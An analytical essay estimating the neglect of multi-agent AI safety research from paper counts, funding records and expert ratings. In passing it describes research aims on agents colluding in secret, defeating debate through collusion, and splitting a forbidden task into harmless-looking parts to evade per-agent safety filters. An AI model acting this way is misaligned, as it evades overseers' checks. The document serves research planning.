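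In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including workshop papers in the proceedings. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove false matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms. That is 2.8% of the initial set, close to the 3.1% that Silva found over the same years.

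Although these percentages are similar, the two surveys mostly count different papers as AI safety. Silva matched 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers with her own data and found that only 27% were in her safety class, while 31% were in reliability and 32% in general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller use an older, broader idea of safety that includes making models robust to unusual data.

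Some filters exclude multi-agent work before anyone classifies it. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers from five companies and six American universities, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. A paper generally entered the sample only if its title or abstract contained a term such as "language model" or "transformer". This suits a study of generative AI but excludes most MARL research on simple simulated agents. Strauss and colleagues describe safety research on agents as "notably absent" among the companies. Their category combines multi-agent safety with the safety of single autonomous agents, so even a high count would not have been evidence of much work on interactions.

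Some other surveys have no category for multi-agent papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers found up to November 2023 and sorted them by eight types of risk, such as adversarial attacks, unsafe exploration and noisy data. None of the eight covers interactions between systems. A paper on colluding agents would have to go under a heading like undesirable behaviour, where readers of the results could not tell it was included. The search also required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which an economist writing about auctions has little reason to use.

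A search through citations does not need such keywords. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 safety papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used the AI model Claude to keep those clearly about safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, including preprints. This method finds papers with unusual titles, but only if they cite the safety literature. It would miss a relevant solution by a mechanism designer who had not read that literature, so it probably undercounts the adjacent work that makes neglect hard to estimate.

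| Survey | Papers considered | Safety papers | Multi-agent safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tracker | 55,794 from three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 45 |
| Silva | 69,290 from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 19 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 from twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874, plus 609 mixed with ethics | No such category |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 from eleven institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | Combined with single-agent safety |
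| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 2,783 search results, up to November 2023 | 383 | No such category |
| Delaney and colleagues | Papers from three companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 | 0 |

### One label or several

When each paper gets only one label, a large part of a small topic's literature can be counted under larger topics. The tracker has 45 multi-agent papers and 2,283 other safety papers. If one in fifty of the others had multi-agent safety as a second subject, allowing two labels per paper would double the multi-agent count to about 90. If one in twenty did, the count would reach about 160. The same rates would hardly change the count for interpretability.

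One in fifty seems likely enough, because several established safety methods use more than one AI system. In debate, for instance, two copies of a model argue against each other and a human picks the winner. Delaney and colleagues reasonably put debate under human feedback, but they also point out that collusion between the models would defeat its purpose. A paper on preventing that collusion belongs under both human feedback and multi-agent safety.

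When papers can have several labels, the topic totals add up to more than the number of papers. This is harmless for estimating how much has been written about multi-agent safety, but it distorts comparisons of shares, since a topic that is often a second label looks bigger than one that usually stands alone. A paper can also get a second label just because its abstract mentions a topic in passing.

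A compromise is to divide each paper's count among categories. Strauss and colleagues do this for institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, adds half a paper to OpenAI's total. A survey could divide papers by subject in the same way, although someone would have to decide the proportions. Silva already records an optional second subdomain for each paper, but the published counts use only the first. Once those data are public, anyone could count the safety papers that have multi-agent safety as their second subject.

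### Melting Pot under different rules

Melting Pot is a collection of simulated social situations. Researchers train agents in a situation and then test them with unfamiliar partners, for example to see whether they still cooperate. DeepMind researchers presented the first version at ICML in 2021 and later released an expanded one in a preprint titled "Melting Pot 2.0".

The preprint falls within the period that Delaney and colleagues searched, but its title contains none of their safety terms, so no reviewer judged its relevance. If the search had included the term "Melting Pot", a reviewer would have had to decide whether a test of cooperation helps to prevent large-scale accidents. If the reviewer had decided that it does, the count for multi-agent safety would have been 1 of 81 papers instead of 0 of 80.

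The tracker excludes preprints, so it omits the preprint. The 2021 version is among the 55,794 papers, but its abstract is mostly about how well agents generalise to new situations, so a language model would probably class it as general capabilities. If the abstract had described the same experiments but opened with the danger of AI agents that fail to cooperate, the model might have classed the paper as multi-agent safety, which would have raised that count from 45 to 46.

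Strauss and colleagues would probably exclude both versions of Melting Pot, since neither is about language models. In the citation-based database, a version would qualify as a candidate if it cited three of the initial papers. A count of MARL papers would include both. None of these rules measures how much we can learn from Melting Pot about the agents that companies now deploy.

### Papers in the adjacent fields

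Governance is the only adjacent field with published counts from these conferences. The tracker has 26 papers on policy and governance in its safety class. Silva has 21 in the safety class and another 183 on governance and law in the ethics class, 140 of them about regulation and standards. That is a total of 204 governance papers, compared with 19 on multi-agent safety. But computing conferences publish only a small part of governance research, much of which appears in law journals or think tank reports.

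The counts for the other fields are rough guesses, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two. Perhaps 1 to 2% of the papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS concern MARL, which would be about 800 of the tracker's 55,794. Game theory and economic design, including work on auctions and on how learning systems reach an equilibrium, might account for slightly under 1%, or about 500. Social choice is smaller, with perhaps 100 papers. As in the headcount, a paper that fits two fields counts only once.

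Specialist conferences add to the count. AAMAS publishes about 200 full papers a year, which would come to about 1,600 in eight years. The ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC), where much computer science research on auctions and voting appears, publishes roughly 150 a year, or 1,200 over the same period. Researchers normally publish a paper in only one conference's proceedings, so adding these totals to the others causes little double counting. However, some of the papers, such as those on school admissions or kidney exchange, have nothing to do with AI agents.

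A count of arXiv papers by category would be larger than a conference count but not much more relevant. arXiv has one category for multi-agent systems and one for computer science and game theory, which together probably receive thousands of papers a year. It has none for social choice or AI safety, and the multi-agent category now includes many papers on using teams of language models just to do a task better. Authors also choose the categories themselves and often list a paper in several.

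Counting papers instead of people also changes the relative size of the fields. In the headcount, economics and game theory added more people than MARL did. At machine learning conferences they probably add fewer papers than MARL, because most economists publish in economics journals. A count based on these conferences therefore understates the size of economics, and a count based on a register of economists would leave out most MARL research.

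The table below starts with the tracker's multi-agent papers, then widens the field's border in the same order as the headcount. All totals after the first row depend on guesses.

| Border | Papers added | Running total | The 45 core papers as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core, one label per paper | 45 (the tracker) | 45 | 100% |
| Core, two labels per paper | About 45 (if one other safety paper in fifty qualifies) | About 90 | 50% |
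| Plus MARL | About 800 (guess) | About 900 | 5% |
| Plus social choice | About 100 (guess) | About 1,000 | 4.5% |
| Plus game theory and economic design | About 500 (guess) | About 1,500 | 3% |
| Plus AI governance | 26 (the tracker) | About 1,500 | 3% |
| Same fields, with AAMAS and EC | About 2,800 (guess) | About 4,300 | 1% |

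## Counts of funding

A count of funding comes closer to measuring effort than a count of papers, because most of the money pays for people's time. It can also include effort that has not started yet, since funders often announce a budget long before the researchers begin. This makes it easy to confuse money committed, awarded and spent. A funder commits money by setting a sum aside for a subject, and awards money by offering part of that sum to a particular project. The project then spends the money, often over several years. A neglect estimate for 2026 should ideally use what projects spend in 2026, but most announcements give commitments.

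### The 2026 multi-agent safety call

Schmidt Sciences runs its 2026 call jointly with Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supports the call. The partners launched it on 11 June 2026 with up to $10 million, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious work, and projects last one or two years. The full $10 million would pay for ten of the largest grants or about 33 grants of $300,000.

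Applications closed on 8 August, and the partners planned to announce the recipients in autumn. As of 7 October 2026, no list seems to be public. The $10 million is therefore the most the partners have committed to give, rather than a total of grants known to have been awarded.

Ten million dollars is still a lot of money for such a small field. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including computing and overheads, it would support 25 people for two years, slightly more than the 21 FTEs in the re-sorted core. But the core would double only if the money brought in people who would otherwise have done something else, and some of it will probably go to researchers who already work on these problems.

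The call has four research clusters. One covers building realistic test environments, such as a virtual marketplace in which agents from many firms trade with each other. Another covers how groups of agents behave, for example whether they can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts so that no single agent's safety filter reacts. The third is infrastructure, which involves testing the systems that agents will use to identify themselves, build reputations and make binding promises. The fourth is oversight, which involves finding ways to detect secret coordination and to trace a failure to the agent that caused it.

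### A border drawn by funders

Schmidt Sciences also lists ten kinds of work that the call will not fund. The examples in this table are only illustrations.

| Out of scope | Example | Field it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of single agents | Protecting one assistant from malicious web pages | The rest of AI safety |
| Solutions that need one principal in control | A monitor that can switch off every agent a company runs | The rest of AI safety |
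| Work mainly meant to raise capabilities | Getting a team of agents to write code faster | MARL |
| Training individual agents to cooperate, with no test of the wider system | A model that cooperates well with one partner | MARL |
| Toy systems | A repeated two-player game with no plan for extending the results | MARL, game theory |
| Existing mechanisms applied unchanged | A seller rating designed for people, given to agents that can copy themselves | Economic design |
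| AI that helps people cooperate | An AI mediator for a town meeting | Social choice |
| Non-technical work | A legal analysis of who is liable when agents collude | AI governance |
| Unequal access to agents | A tool that gives poorer users stronger agents | AI governance |
| Commercial products | A paid service for managing agents | Companies |

These rules exclude a lot of work in all four adjacent fields, but no field entirely. The call asks for mechanism design, so an economist can propose a rule that discourages collusion among today's most advanced agents. The same economist could not get funding for a simple auction model without a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. A headcount can't easily reproduce this border, because one researcher may have work on both sides of it.

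The call's rule on capabilities is also stricter than the AI Safety Research Tracker's. The call excludes any project whose main contribution is better performance, however the applicants describe it, whereas the Tracker's classification of a paper can depend on how the abstract is worded.

The Schmidt Sciences call excludes single-principal solutions and AI for human cooperation, so it is mostly about multi/multi delegation and would probably not cover the flatmates' shared heating system. Excluded topics can still matter for safety. Schmidt Sciences left some out because other funders or programmes already support them, and it describes unequal access to agents as related to multi-agent safety but a separate agenda.

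Even one of the call's partners, the Cooperative AI Foundation, has funded work that these rules would exclude. Its two published lists of grants (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024, 2025) include 17 grants worth about $3.7 million in total. Judging by the summaries, three of them, worth about $480,000 together, would not qualify: one for AI support in humanitarian negotiations, one for a study of international security aimed at diplomats, and one for ways to combine a group's preferences into a policy for an AI system. Another four, also worth about $480,000 together, use simple simulated agents and might fail the rule on toy systems. The call would thus exclude up to about a quarter of this money, partly because some of the projects began in 2023, when capable language-model agents barely existed.

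The funders expect markets to solve some multi-agent problems while others "fall through the gaps", and they want to pay for work that companies would leave undone. One of Schmidt Sciences' selection criteria is whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes a commercial solution unlikely. On its website, the Cooperative AI Foundation similarly judges neglectedness by whether somebody would probably do the work anyway.

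The funders judge neglect by forecasting future effort, so their judgment can differ from a count of present effort. A problem inside one company's team of agents may have few researchers and still not be neglected in the funders' sense, because the company has a commercial reason to solve it. Collusion between pricing agents could remain neglected even if many more people worked on agents. The forecast is plausible but harder to check than a headcount, and the funders have not published a list of the problems they expect markets to solve.

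### One charity's money in 2024

The Cooperative AI Foundation is the only funder of the field's core that publishes detailed accounts. These amounts come from its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024).

| Stage | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to the foundation | $11.4 million | Four years of support from one donor, Macroscopic Ventures |
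| Received | £2.37 million | Income in 2024, nearly all of it that year's $3.0 million from Macroscopic |
| Awarded to research projects | £657,000 | Three new grants |
| Recorded as grants | £1.03 million | New research grants, PhD fellowships and smaller payments |
| Total spending | £1.73 million | Grants, staff, events and other costs |

Someone could quote any of these figures as the foundation's funding in 2024, and the largest is about thirteen times the smallest. (This and later conversions assume £1 = $1.30.) Adding them together would be worse. The accounts list grants to Harvard, the University of Michigan and the University of Washington that total £679,000. These are almost certainly the three new grants that the trustees value at £657,000, converted from dollars at a different exchange rate, so the £1.03 million already includes them and a sum would count them twice.

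Even the audited figure for grants includes some money that was promised but not yet paid, because the foundation records a grant as spending when it makes the offer, unless the offer has conditions. The projects at Michigan and Washington run until 2026 and the one at Harvard until 2027, so most of the £679,000 will pay for work after 2024.

Single years can mislead for the same reason. The Cooperative AI Foundation spent £92,000 in 2022, £2.35 million in 2023 and £1.73 million in 2024, according to *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, from the Charity Commission for England and Wales. Comparing only 2022 with 2023 might suggest that the field grew 26-fold in a year. The three-year average of about £1.4 million ($1.8 million) is a better guide.

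The foundation may not have been short of money. It received just over 350 applications for research grants in 2024 and funded three, with two more under revision. At the end of the year it had £2.7 million in reserves, although its policy required only about £150,000. For the next round it made its guidelines more specific, hoping to fund more and better proposals. If a lack of good proposals limited its spending, the low spending does not show that an extra million pounds would have achieved much. The foundation may instead have been too selective or have been saving for later years.

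Grants also cover only part of what the research costs. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon $500,000 for 2021 to 2025, which is at most about $125,000 a year. Eight FTEs, McAleese's figure for the group, would cost several times as much, so most of the money must come from elsewhere. The foundation's first PhD fellowships, awarded in 2024, included full funding for eight students, but its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers each student $7,600 a year for conferences, computing and wellbeing, plus small equipment grants, and does not cover tuition or living costs. A university or another funder has to pay for the student's time, and that money is unlikely to be labelled as funding for multi-agent safety.

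### Other core money

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme funds tools and theory that would let AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as nearly £50 million. The first cohort has seven teams building tools and two working on theory, and further grants follow every quarter. ARIA does not list the sum for each project or the years the budget covers. Spread evenly over three to five years, the budget would be £10–17 million a year, roughly six to ten times what the Cooperative AI Foundation spent in 2024.

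Some of this work may not belong in the core. One team is designing ways for agents to agree on how to interact, which clearly belongs there. Another supplies data from automated manufacturing, and a third embeds watermarks in robots' movements. Both projects could help agents trust each other, but a researcher sorting papers by subject might put them under manufacturing and robotics. The programme also pays for cryptography that would be useful for a single AI system.

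The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has a smaller fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who share more than $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each. One of them, the Institute for Decentralized AI, is funded for a project on oversight of multi-agent networks. It also has a Scaling Trust project, so a list of organisations compiled from funders' announcements could include it twice. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* also invites work on multi-agent security, but there is no known total to add to the count.

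Schmidt Sciences supports research on the risks of advanced AI through its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. There seems to be no public figure for the programme's spending on multi-agent work. Because the 2026 call belongs to both this programme and another on AI agents, adding a separate estimate for the programme might count the same grants twice.

### How the same money gets counted twice

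Several partners have announced the 2026 call on their own websites. Google DeepMind has a post about it, Schmidt Sciences hosts the call, and the Cooperative AI Foundation has at least two pages. The foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) describes a fund of "up to" $10 million, whereas its *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* omits "up to". Someone who added up the money funder by funder could count the same $10 million once for each partner.

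It is not yet possible to divide the call's $10 million correctly among the partners, because they have not published their shares. According to Schmidt Sciences, a specific party or parties will fund each project. If ARIA paid $2 million of the total from its Scaling Trust budget, adding that budget's £50 million to the call's $10 million would count the $2 million twice. The call advances Scaling Trust's aims, but no public source shows which budget ARIA will use.

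Donations passed from one funder to another can be counted more than once. Suppose Macroscopic gives $300,000 to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which then awards it to a project in the 2026 call. The money would appear in Macroscopic's giving, the foundation's income, the foundation's grants and the call's total. Counting money only when it reaches a research project avoids this, but requires a list of awards with the funder of each.

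Counting a multi-year budget in a single year inflates annual figures. A two-year grant of $1 million is $500,000 a year. Schmidt Sciences also funds large projects through a series of one-year gifts and does not guarantee the later ones, so the second $500,000 may not be paid.

Sums described as "up to" some amount are harder to correct. *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists 20 projects with grants of up to £200,000 each, so their total could be as high as £4 million, or far lower. Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) describes a programme whose 19 studies could receive up to $200,000 each, or $3.8 million in all. The actual total was over $3 million, about 80% of the limit. Other programmes may fall further below their limits. The jobs programme also shows that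 a search for "AI" and "economics" will find money that has nothing to do with multi-agent safety.

### Funding in the adjacent fields

The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* lists economics and game theory among the project's fields, alongside cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity. According to Granted, a website about research funding, the project started with £15 million, and Schmidt Sciences was one of its first backers. Adding the original budget, OpenAI's contribution and the new total as if they were separate would give almost £48 million.

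The first round funded about 60 projects. If they had shared the whole £27 million, the average grant would have been £450,000, but the organisers planned a second round, so the true average is probably lower. It is unclear how much went to economics and game theory. Only some of that work would concern several AI systems with different principals, since game theorists also study how one person can supervise one AI system that knows more than the person does. The relevant part could be anything from a small fraction to most of the fund.

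Philanthropy for AI governance is spread over many funders, who describe their money in different ways. The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* gives a pledge, while the fund's *Our impact in 2024* gives €3.5 million in new grants for that year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a total of $34.33 million in recommended grants, but this total covers much more than governance. Recipients had already received $6.15 million of it, and another $8.83 million depended on their raising matching donations.

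A loose definition of governance would make the total far larger. Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) describes more than $75 million in AI grants from one foundation in a single year. Some of this money supports United Nations work on sharing AI's benefits, which might count as governance. Other grants pay for farming advice and forecasting in medical emergencies. Including all these grants would add more than twenty times the European fund's 2024 grants to the total, but would barely change the count of people who study conflict between AI agents.

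Public science funding is even harder to divide. Granted's *State of AI Grants 2026* (2026) puts US federal money for AI research at about $3 billion. This figure is rough, because Granted writes for grant-seekers and is not a statistical source. If MARL's share of the money matched its guessed 1 to 2% share of papers at the main machine learning conferences, MARL would receive $30–60 million a year from the US government. For economics and social choice, grants would show only part of the effort, because universities pay professors to do research as part of their jobs.

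Another way to estimate funding in these fields is to multiply the earlier headcount by a guess at the average cost per researcher. A thousand MARL researchers at $100,000 each, an average set low because many are students, would cost $100 million a year. This method has the advantage of including university salaries, but because it relies on the headcount, it can't independently confirm it, even if the wide totals for funding and headcount are both at least a hundred times the core figures.

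Only the first row of the table below comes from audited spending, and it is a lower bound. It omits other funders, four grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation made in 2025 but had not published by July of that year, the university salaries of people like Conitzer, and AI companies' own spending on multi-agent safety, which could exceed everything else in the core. Known grants also give only a lower bound for AI governance. The European AI & Society Fund's €3.5 million is certain, but it is too little to pay about 400 people, so the table uses staff costs instead.

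The other ranges combine budgets with guesses. ARIA's share of the 2026 call may appear in two rows, and some economists paid by the Alignment Project may appear again under economics, but both overlaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the wide totals. Adding up all the low ends and all the high ends separately makes the last ranges wider than they should be. An extra $1 million a year would increase the first row by almost half and the final total by at most 0.6%.

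| Border | Added per year | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core, Cooperative AI Foundation only | At least $2.2 million | At least $2 million | Spending in 2024 |
| Plus the 2026 call | $0–10 million | $2–12 million | From no awards to the full sum in one-year projects |
| Plus Scaling Trust | $13–22 million | $15–34 million | £50 million over three to five years (guess) |
| Plus the Alignment Project | $0–18 million | $15–52 million | From none of it relevant to all £27 million over two years |
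| Plus MARL | $30–300 million | $45–350 million | 300 to 3,000 people at $100,000 (guess) |
| Plus social choice | $15–60 million | $60–410 million | 150 to 600 people at $100,000 (guess) |
| Plus game theory and economic design | $70–210 million | $130–620 million | 1,400 authors at $50,000–150,000 (guess) |
| Plus AI governance | $40–90 million | $170–710 million | About 360 to 470 FTEs at $100,000–200,000 (guess) |

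## Expert ratings of neglect

Counts of people, papers and money measure how much effort a field receives, but not whether it is enough. To determine that, someone has to judge what the field has achieved and what it still needs to achieve. Critch (2020) probably made the fullest attempt to do this field by field, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He scored ten areas of AI research out of 10 for their relevance to existential safety, by which he means preventing AI from posing risks at least as grave as human extinction.

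Critch's helpfulness score measures the effect of new contributions to an area, whoever uses them, so likely harmful uses lower it. Educational value is how much a researcher worried about these risks would gain from learning about the area. Neglect is how far an area's technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks is needed. He scored it for 2015 and 2020 and forecast it for 2030. He doesn't count attention as progress, though he notes that "buzz" can predict progress because it draws people in. He calls the scores "entirely subjective" and deferred to almost nobody in choosing them.

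| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch's table has no row for multi-agent safety. The only area Critch classes as multi/multi is accountability, which covers ways to hold people and institutions responsible for what their systems do.

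Critch gave MARL 2 for helpfulness because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which could endanger people. He thought the most useful projects get separately trained agents with competing objectives to cooperate, since this could prevent destructive conflicts between fleets. But machines that cooperate well with each other might also exclude humans. As for neglect, MARL had already "picked up a lot" by 2020, and he expected it to keep growing because agents that train against each other get a steady supply of new challenges.

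Computational social choice studies algorithms for making group decisions. Critch includes mechanism design and algorithmic game theory in it, even if the researchers in those areas wouldn't, so this row also covers much of those two fields. His case for the field is that once developers can align powerful AI with an individual user, they will come under pressure to sell that ability widely, and society will then become too fast and complex for people to monitor. Algorithms will have to hold other algorithms to account, and somebody has to work out the principles they should enforce. Critch thinks it would be a terrible idea to leave this to future AI systems, because people who hadn't studied the questions couldn't check the answers.

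### Why a busy field can score as neglected

Critch describes computational social choice as more mature than research on fairness, yet he gave it a higher neglect score in 2020 (5, compared with 3 for fairness). He expected computational social choice to become more popular over the next ten years but lowered its score by only one point, apparently because he expected the need for it to grow too. A field's neglect stays the same on this definition if its knowledge and the world's need for that knowledge both double.

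Widening the borders has a very different effect under this definition than in the headcounts, where adding MARL and social choice to even the largest core makes the problem look over thirty times less neglected. Critch scored those two fields 4 and 5 in 2020, compared with 7 for accountability. In his view, the extra people work in fields that are themselves well short of what is needed.

The definition is weak in one respect, because "what is needed" depends partly on how important the area is. Across the ten areas, Critch's scores for helpfulness and for neglect in 2020 correlate at about 0.5. Ten areas are too few to establish much, and agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they decide, is a clear exception, with 3 for helpfulness and 8 for neglect. Still, anyone who ranks the areas by multiplying the two scores may be counting importance twice.

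Critch had trouble applying his own definition to human-robot interaction. The field was fairly large, but he gave it neglect scores of 5, 4 and 3 for the three years because he wanted nearly all AI researchers to move towards it. He said he would have given 4, 3 and 2 for readers who cared about how small a field was.

The scores also reflect only technical progress. Koen Holtman, who once worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out in the comments that regulators already require such companies to document their product development and submit to audits. Governments could require the same of AI developers without any new research. If he is right, accountability's score of 7 overstates how much a lack of research holds back oversight.

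### Disagreement over helpfulness and over neglect

Another commenter scored the same ten areas for 2022 and said the numbers were on-the-spot intuitions. MARL got 1 for helpfulness and 2 for neglect, and computational social choice got 3 for helpfulness and 2 for neglect. Interpolating linearly between Critch's 2020 scores and his 2030 forecasts gives 2022 neglect scores of 3.2 for MARL and 4.8 for social choice. For social choice, the commenter and Critch differ by about three points on neglect and four on helpfulness.

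Across the ten areas, their scores differ by an average of 3.0 points for helpfulness and, after the same adjustment, 1.7 points for neglect. The largest difference is over the helpfulness of preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want. Critch gave it 1 and the commenter gave it 8, although both thought it received plenty of work. Two people's guesses are weak evidence, but the better-known critics of the table also focused on helpfulness.

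Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked what technical research on systems with many principals would remain once developers could align one system with one user. He argued that firms and governments could use aligned systems as they use other tools, and that systems representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He agreed that institutions would need to improve, but thought the improvements would mostly not look like computational social choice and that computer scientists might not be the best people to make them. Critch replied that giving every individual a more powerful agent does not make society healthier and might speed up a destructive outcome. He argued that AI systems would have to be built to fit into society, which means that outsiders must be able to see that they are fair and beneficial.

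Christiano also questioned an assumption behind Critch's low score for research on making systems robust in unfamiliar conditions. Critch had argued that such research mostly leads companies to release products sooner. Christiano suggested that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so better methods would also make the released products more reliable. Critch answered that reliability dominates these decisions so strongly that he treats it as the only factor, in which case companies would release products with the same reliability as before, only earlier. Critch's case against MARL also relies on what companies will do with the results, so someone who shares Christiano's view of robustness might raise the MARL score too.

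Christiano found it notable that Critch placed social choice so far above MARL. He would have ordered the areas differently, though he said he hadn't thought deeply about it. He wanted to understand why problems with many users and systems should matter more "even before considering neglectedness". Critch answered in general terms that he thought an existential failure was more likely to come from other problems than from systems disobeying their users or creators.

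Critch values research that prepares for public demands on AI, such as a demand that it be fair. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, argued that preference learning does this. Such demands usually come in vague everyday language, he wrote, so engineers need a way to train a system towards behaviour they can recognise but not define. Preference learning is largely about how to do that, and robustness research helps the system keep behaving that way in new situations. Critch did not reply to this comment.

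In a separate summary, Shah wrote that he and Critch might agree about how strongly companies are motivated to solve alignment. If so, they differed mainly over whether ordinary governance can handle the remaining risks, and Shah was far more optimistic that it can. More researchers or papers in MARL would not settle that disagreement. A funder who agrees with Shah could accept all of Critch's neglect scores and still spend the money elsewhere.

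A comment by Sammy Martin shows how much a project's score can depend on the field it is assigned to. He was studying how learning agents behave under voting rules and knew of only a handful of papers on the topic. He asked whether using the right voting mechanism to get agents to cooperate wasn't also computational social choice. His project would get a helpfulness score of 2 if classified as multi-agent reinforcement learning and 7 if classified as social choice.

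### The 2030 forecasts in 2026

If neglect fell steadily from Critch's 2020 scores to his forecasts, it would now be about 1.6 for MARL and 4.4 for computational social choice. Checking this would take a new judgement of what each field has achieved and still needs, for which paper counts are only weak evidence. The rough guess of 800 MARL papers since 2019, compared with 100 on social choice, fits his expectation that MARL would stay popular. The 45 papers labelled as multi-agent safety are at least consistent with his doubt that the field would become more "civic-minded".

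A score of 0 would mean that MARL had made all the technical progress the world needs from it. That seems unlikely for agents with different principals. The rules of the 2026 multi-agent safety call exclude a good deal of what MARL researchers do, and the need has changed now that companies deploy language-model agents. A score near 0 by 2030 is more believable for training methods that companies want for their own teams of agents.

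Critch did not consider the field of fairness particularly neglected, but he considered research on fairness for the sake of society-wide safety "quite neglected". The same distinction would help with MARL, where the field as a whole would probably get a low neglect score and cooperation between separately trained agents a much higher one.

For social choice, a score of 4 or 5 looks plausible and would be hard to refute. In the 2026 call, the funders ask for new mechanism design, which suggests that they don't think existing mechanisms are sufficient but doesn't show how far short those mechanisms fall.

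### A survey of 53 experts

Critch's table is one person's view. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 topics in AI reliability and security, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent chose the categories that matched their expertise from a list of 20, then rated the topics in them on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The ICML conference lists a version of *Expert Survey* with "Safety" instead of "Reliability" in its title. It reports the same number of experts and topics, so it should not count as a second survey.

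For importance, respondents rated the claim that solving a topic's core challenges and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). For tractability, they rated the claim that about $10 million more over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores to rank the 76 topics with at least three ratings on each question.

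| Topic | Importance (respondents) | Tractability (respondents) | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Category: multi-agent interactions** | | | |
| Metrics and evaluations | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 8 |
| Safety and emergent functionality | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 11 |
| Transparency and communication protocols | 4.00 (5) | 4.25 (4) | 16 |
| Collusion and emergent collective behaviour | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) | 17 |
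| Network effects and destabilising dynamics | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) | 18 |
| **Category: cooperative AI and mechanism design** | | | |
| Peer incentives and automated mechanism design | 3.00 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 56 |
| Human-AI interaction and collaboration | 3.20 (5) | 3.50 (4) | 57 |
| Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 2.80 (5) | 3.50 (4) | 64 |

The survey has no question about neglect, but its tractability question partly measures it. O'Brien and colleagues asked about a fixed sum of $10 million instead of the usual percentage increase in effort, and that sum is a much larger proportional increase for a tiny field than for a crowded one. A topic can therefore score well because it is easy or because few people have tried it, and the rating does not show which. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* ranks topics in AI security by importance and cost-effectiveness, and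 cost-effectiveness combines ease and neglect in much the same way.

Most of the difference between the two multi-agent categories comes from importance. Topics under multi-agent interactions average 4.4 for importance and 4.0 for tractability, while those under cooperative AI average 3.0 and 3.6. This is nearly the reverse of Critch's table, where the row containing mechanism design scores far above MARL for helpfulness. The comparison is loose because Critch was considering extinction, while the survey's threshold was 100 deaths.

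Wording may explain part of the low scores for mechanism design. The description of the multi-agent category mentions "malicious collective behaviors", whereas the cooperative AI category is about "fostering beneficial multi-agent ecosystems". When the question is about preventing severe harm, a topic described by its dangers has an advantage over one described by its benefits.

The survey's handling of social choice suggests the same. The survey named social choice theory in its description of mechanism design and multi-agent communication, which scored 2.80 for importance. "Manage conflicts between different values", in a category about choosing values for AI, scored 4.50 and ranked tenth. Social choice theorists study how to settle such conflicts, so a funder could place their work near the top or the bottom of the ranking, depending on which topic they assign it to. However, only four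 or five people rated each topic, and the scores may differ because different people with different views rated the two topics.

With so few respondents, one person can move an average a long way. If a respondent who strongly disagreed that mechanism design was important had strongly agreed instead, its score would have risen from 2.80 to 3.60. The six high scores for multi-agent interactions come from much the same seven or so people, so they are not independent findings. Those people did agree closely on at least one topic, multi-agent security, where the variance was 0.29 for importance and 0.40 for tractability. These variances were among the lowest in the survey, and most ratings were within a point of the average. O'Brien and colleagues published variances only for the topics with the most and the least agreement, so the spread for the other eight rows is unknown.

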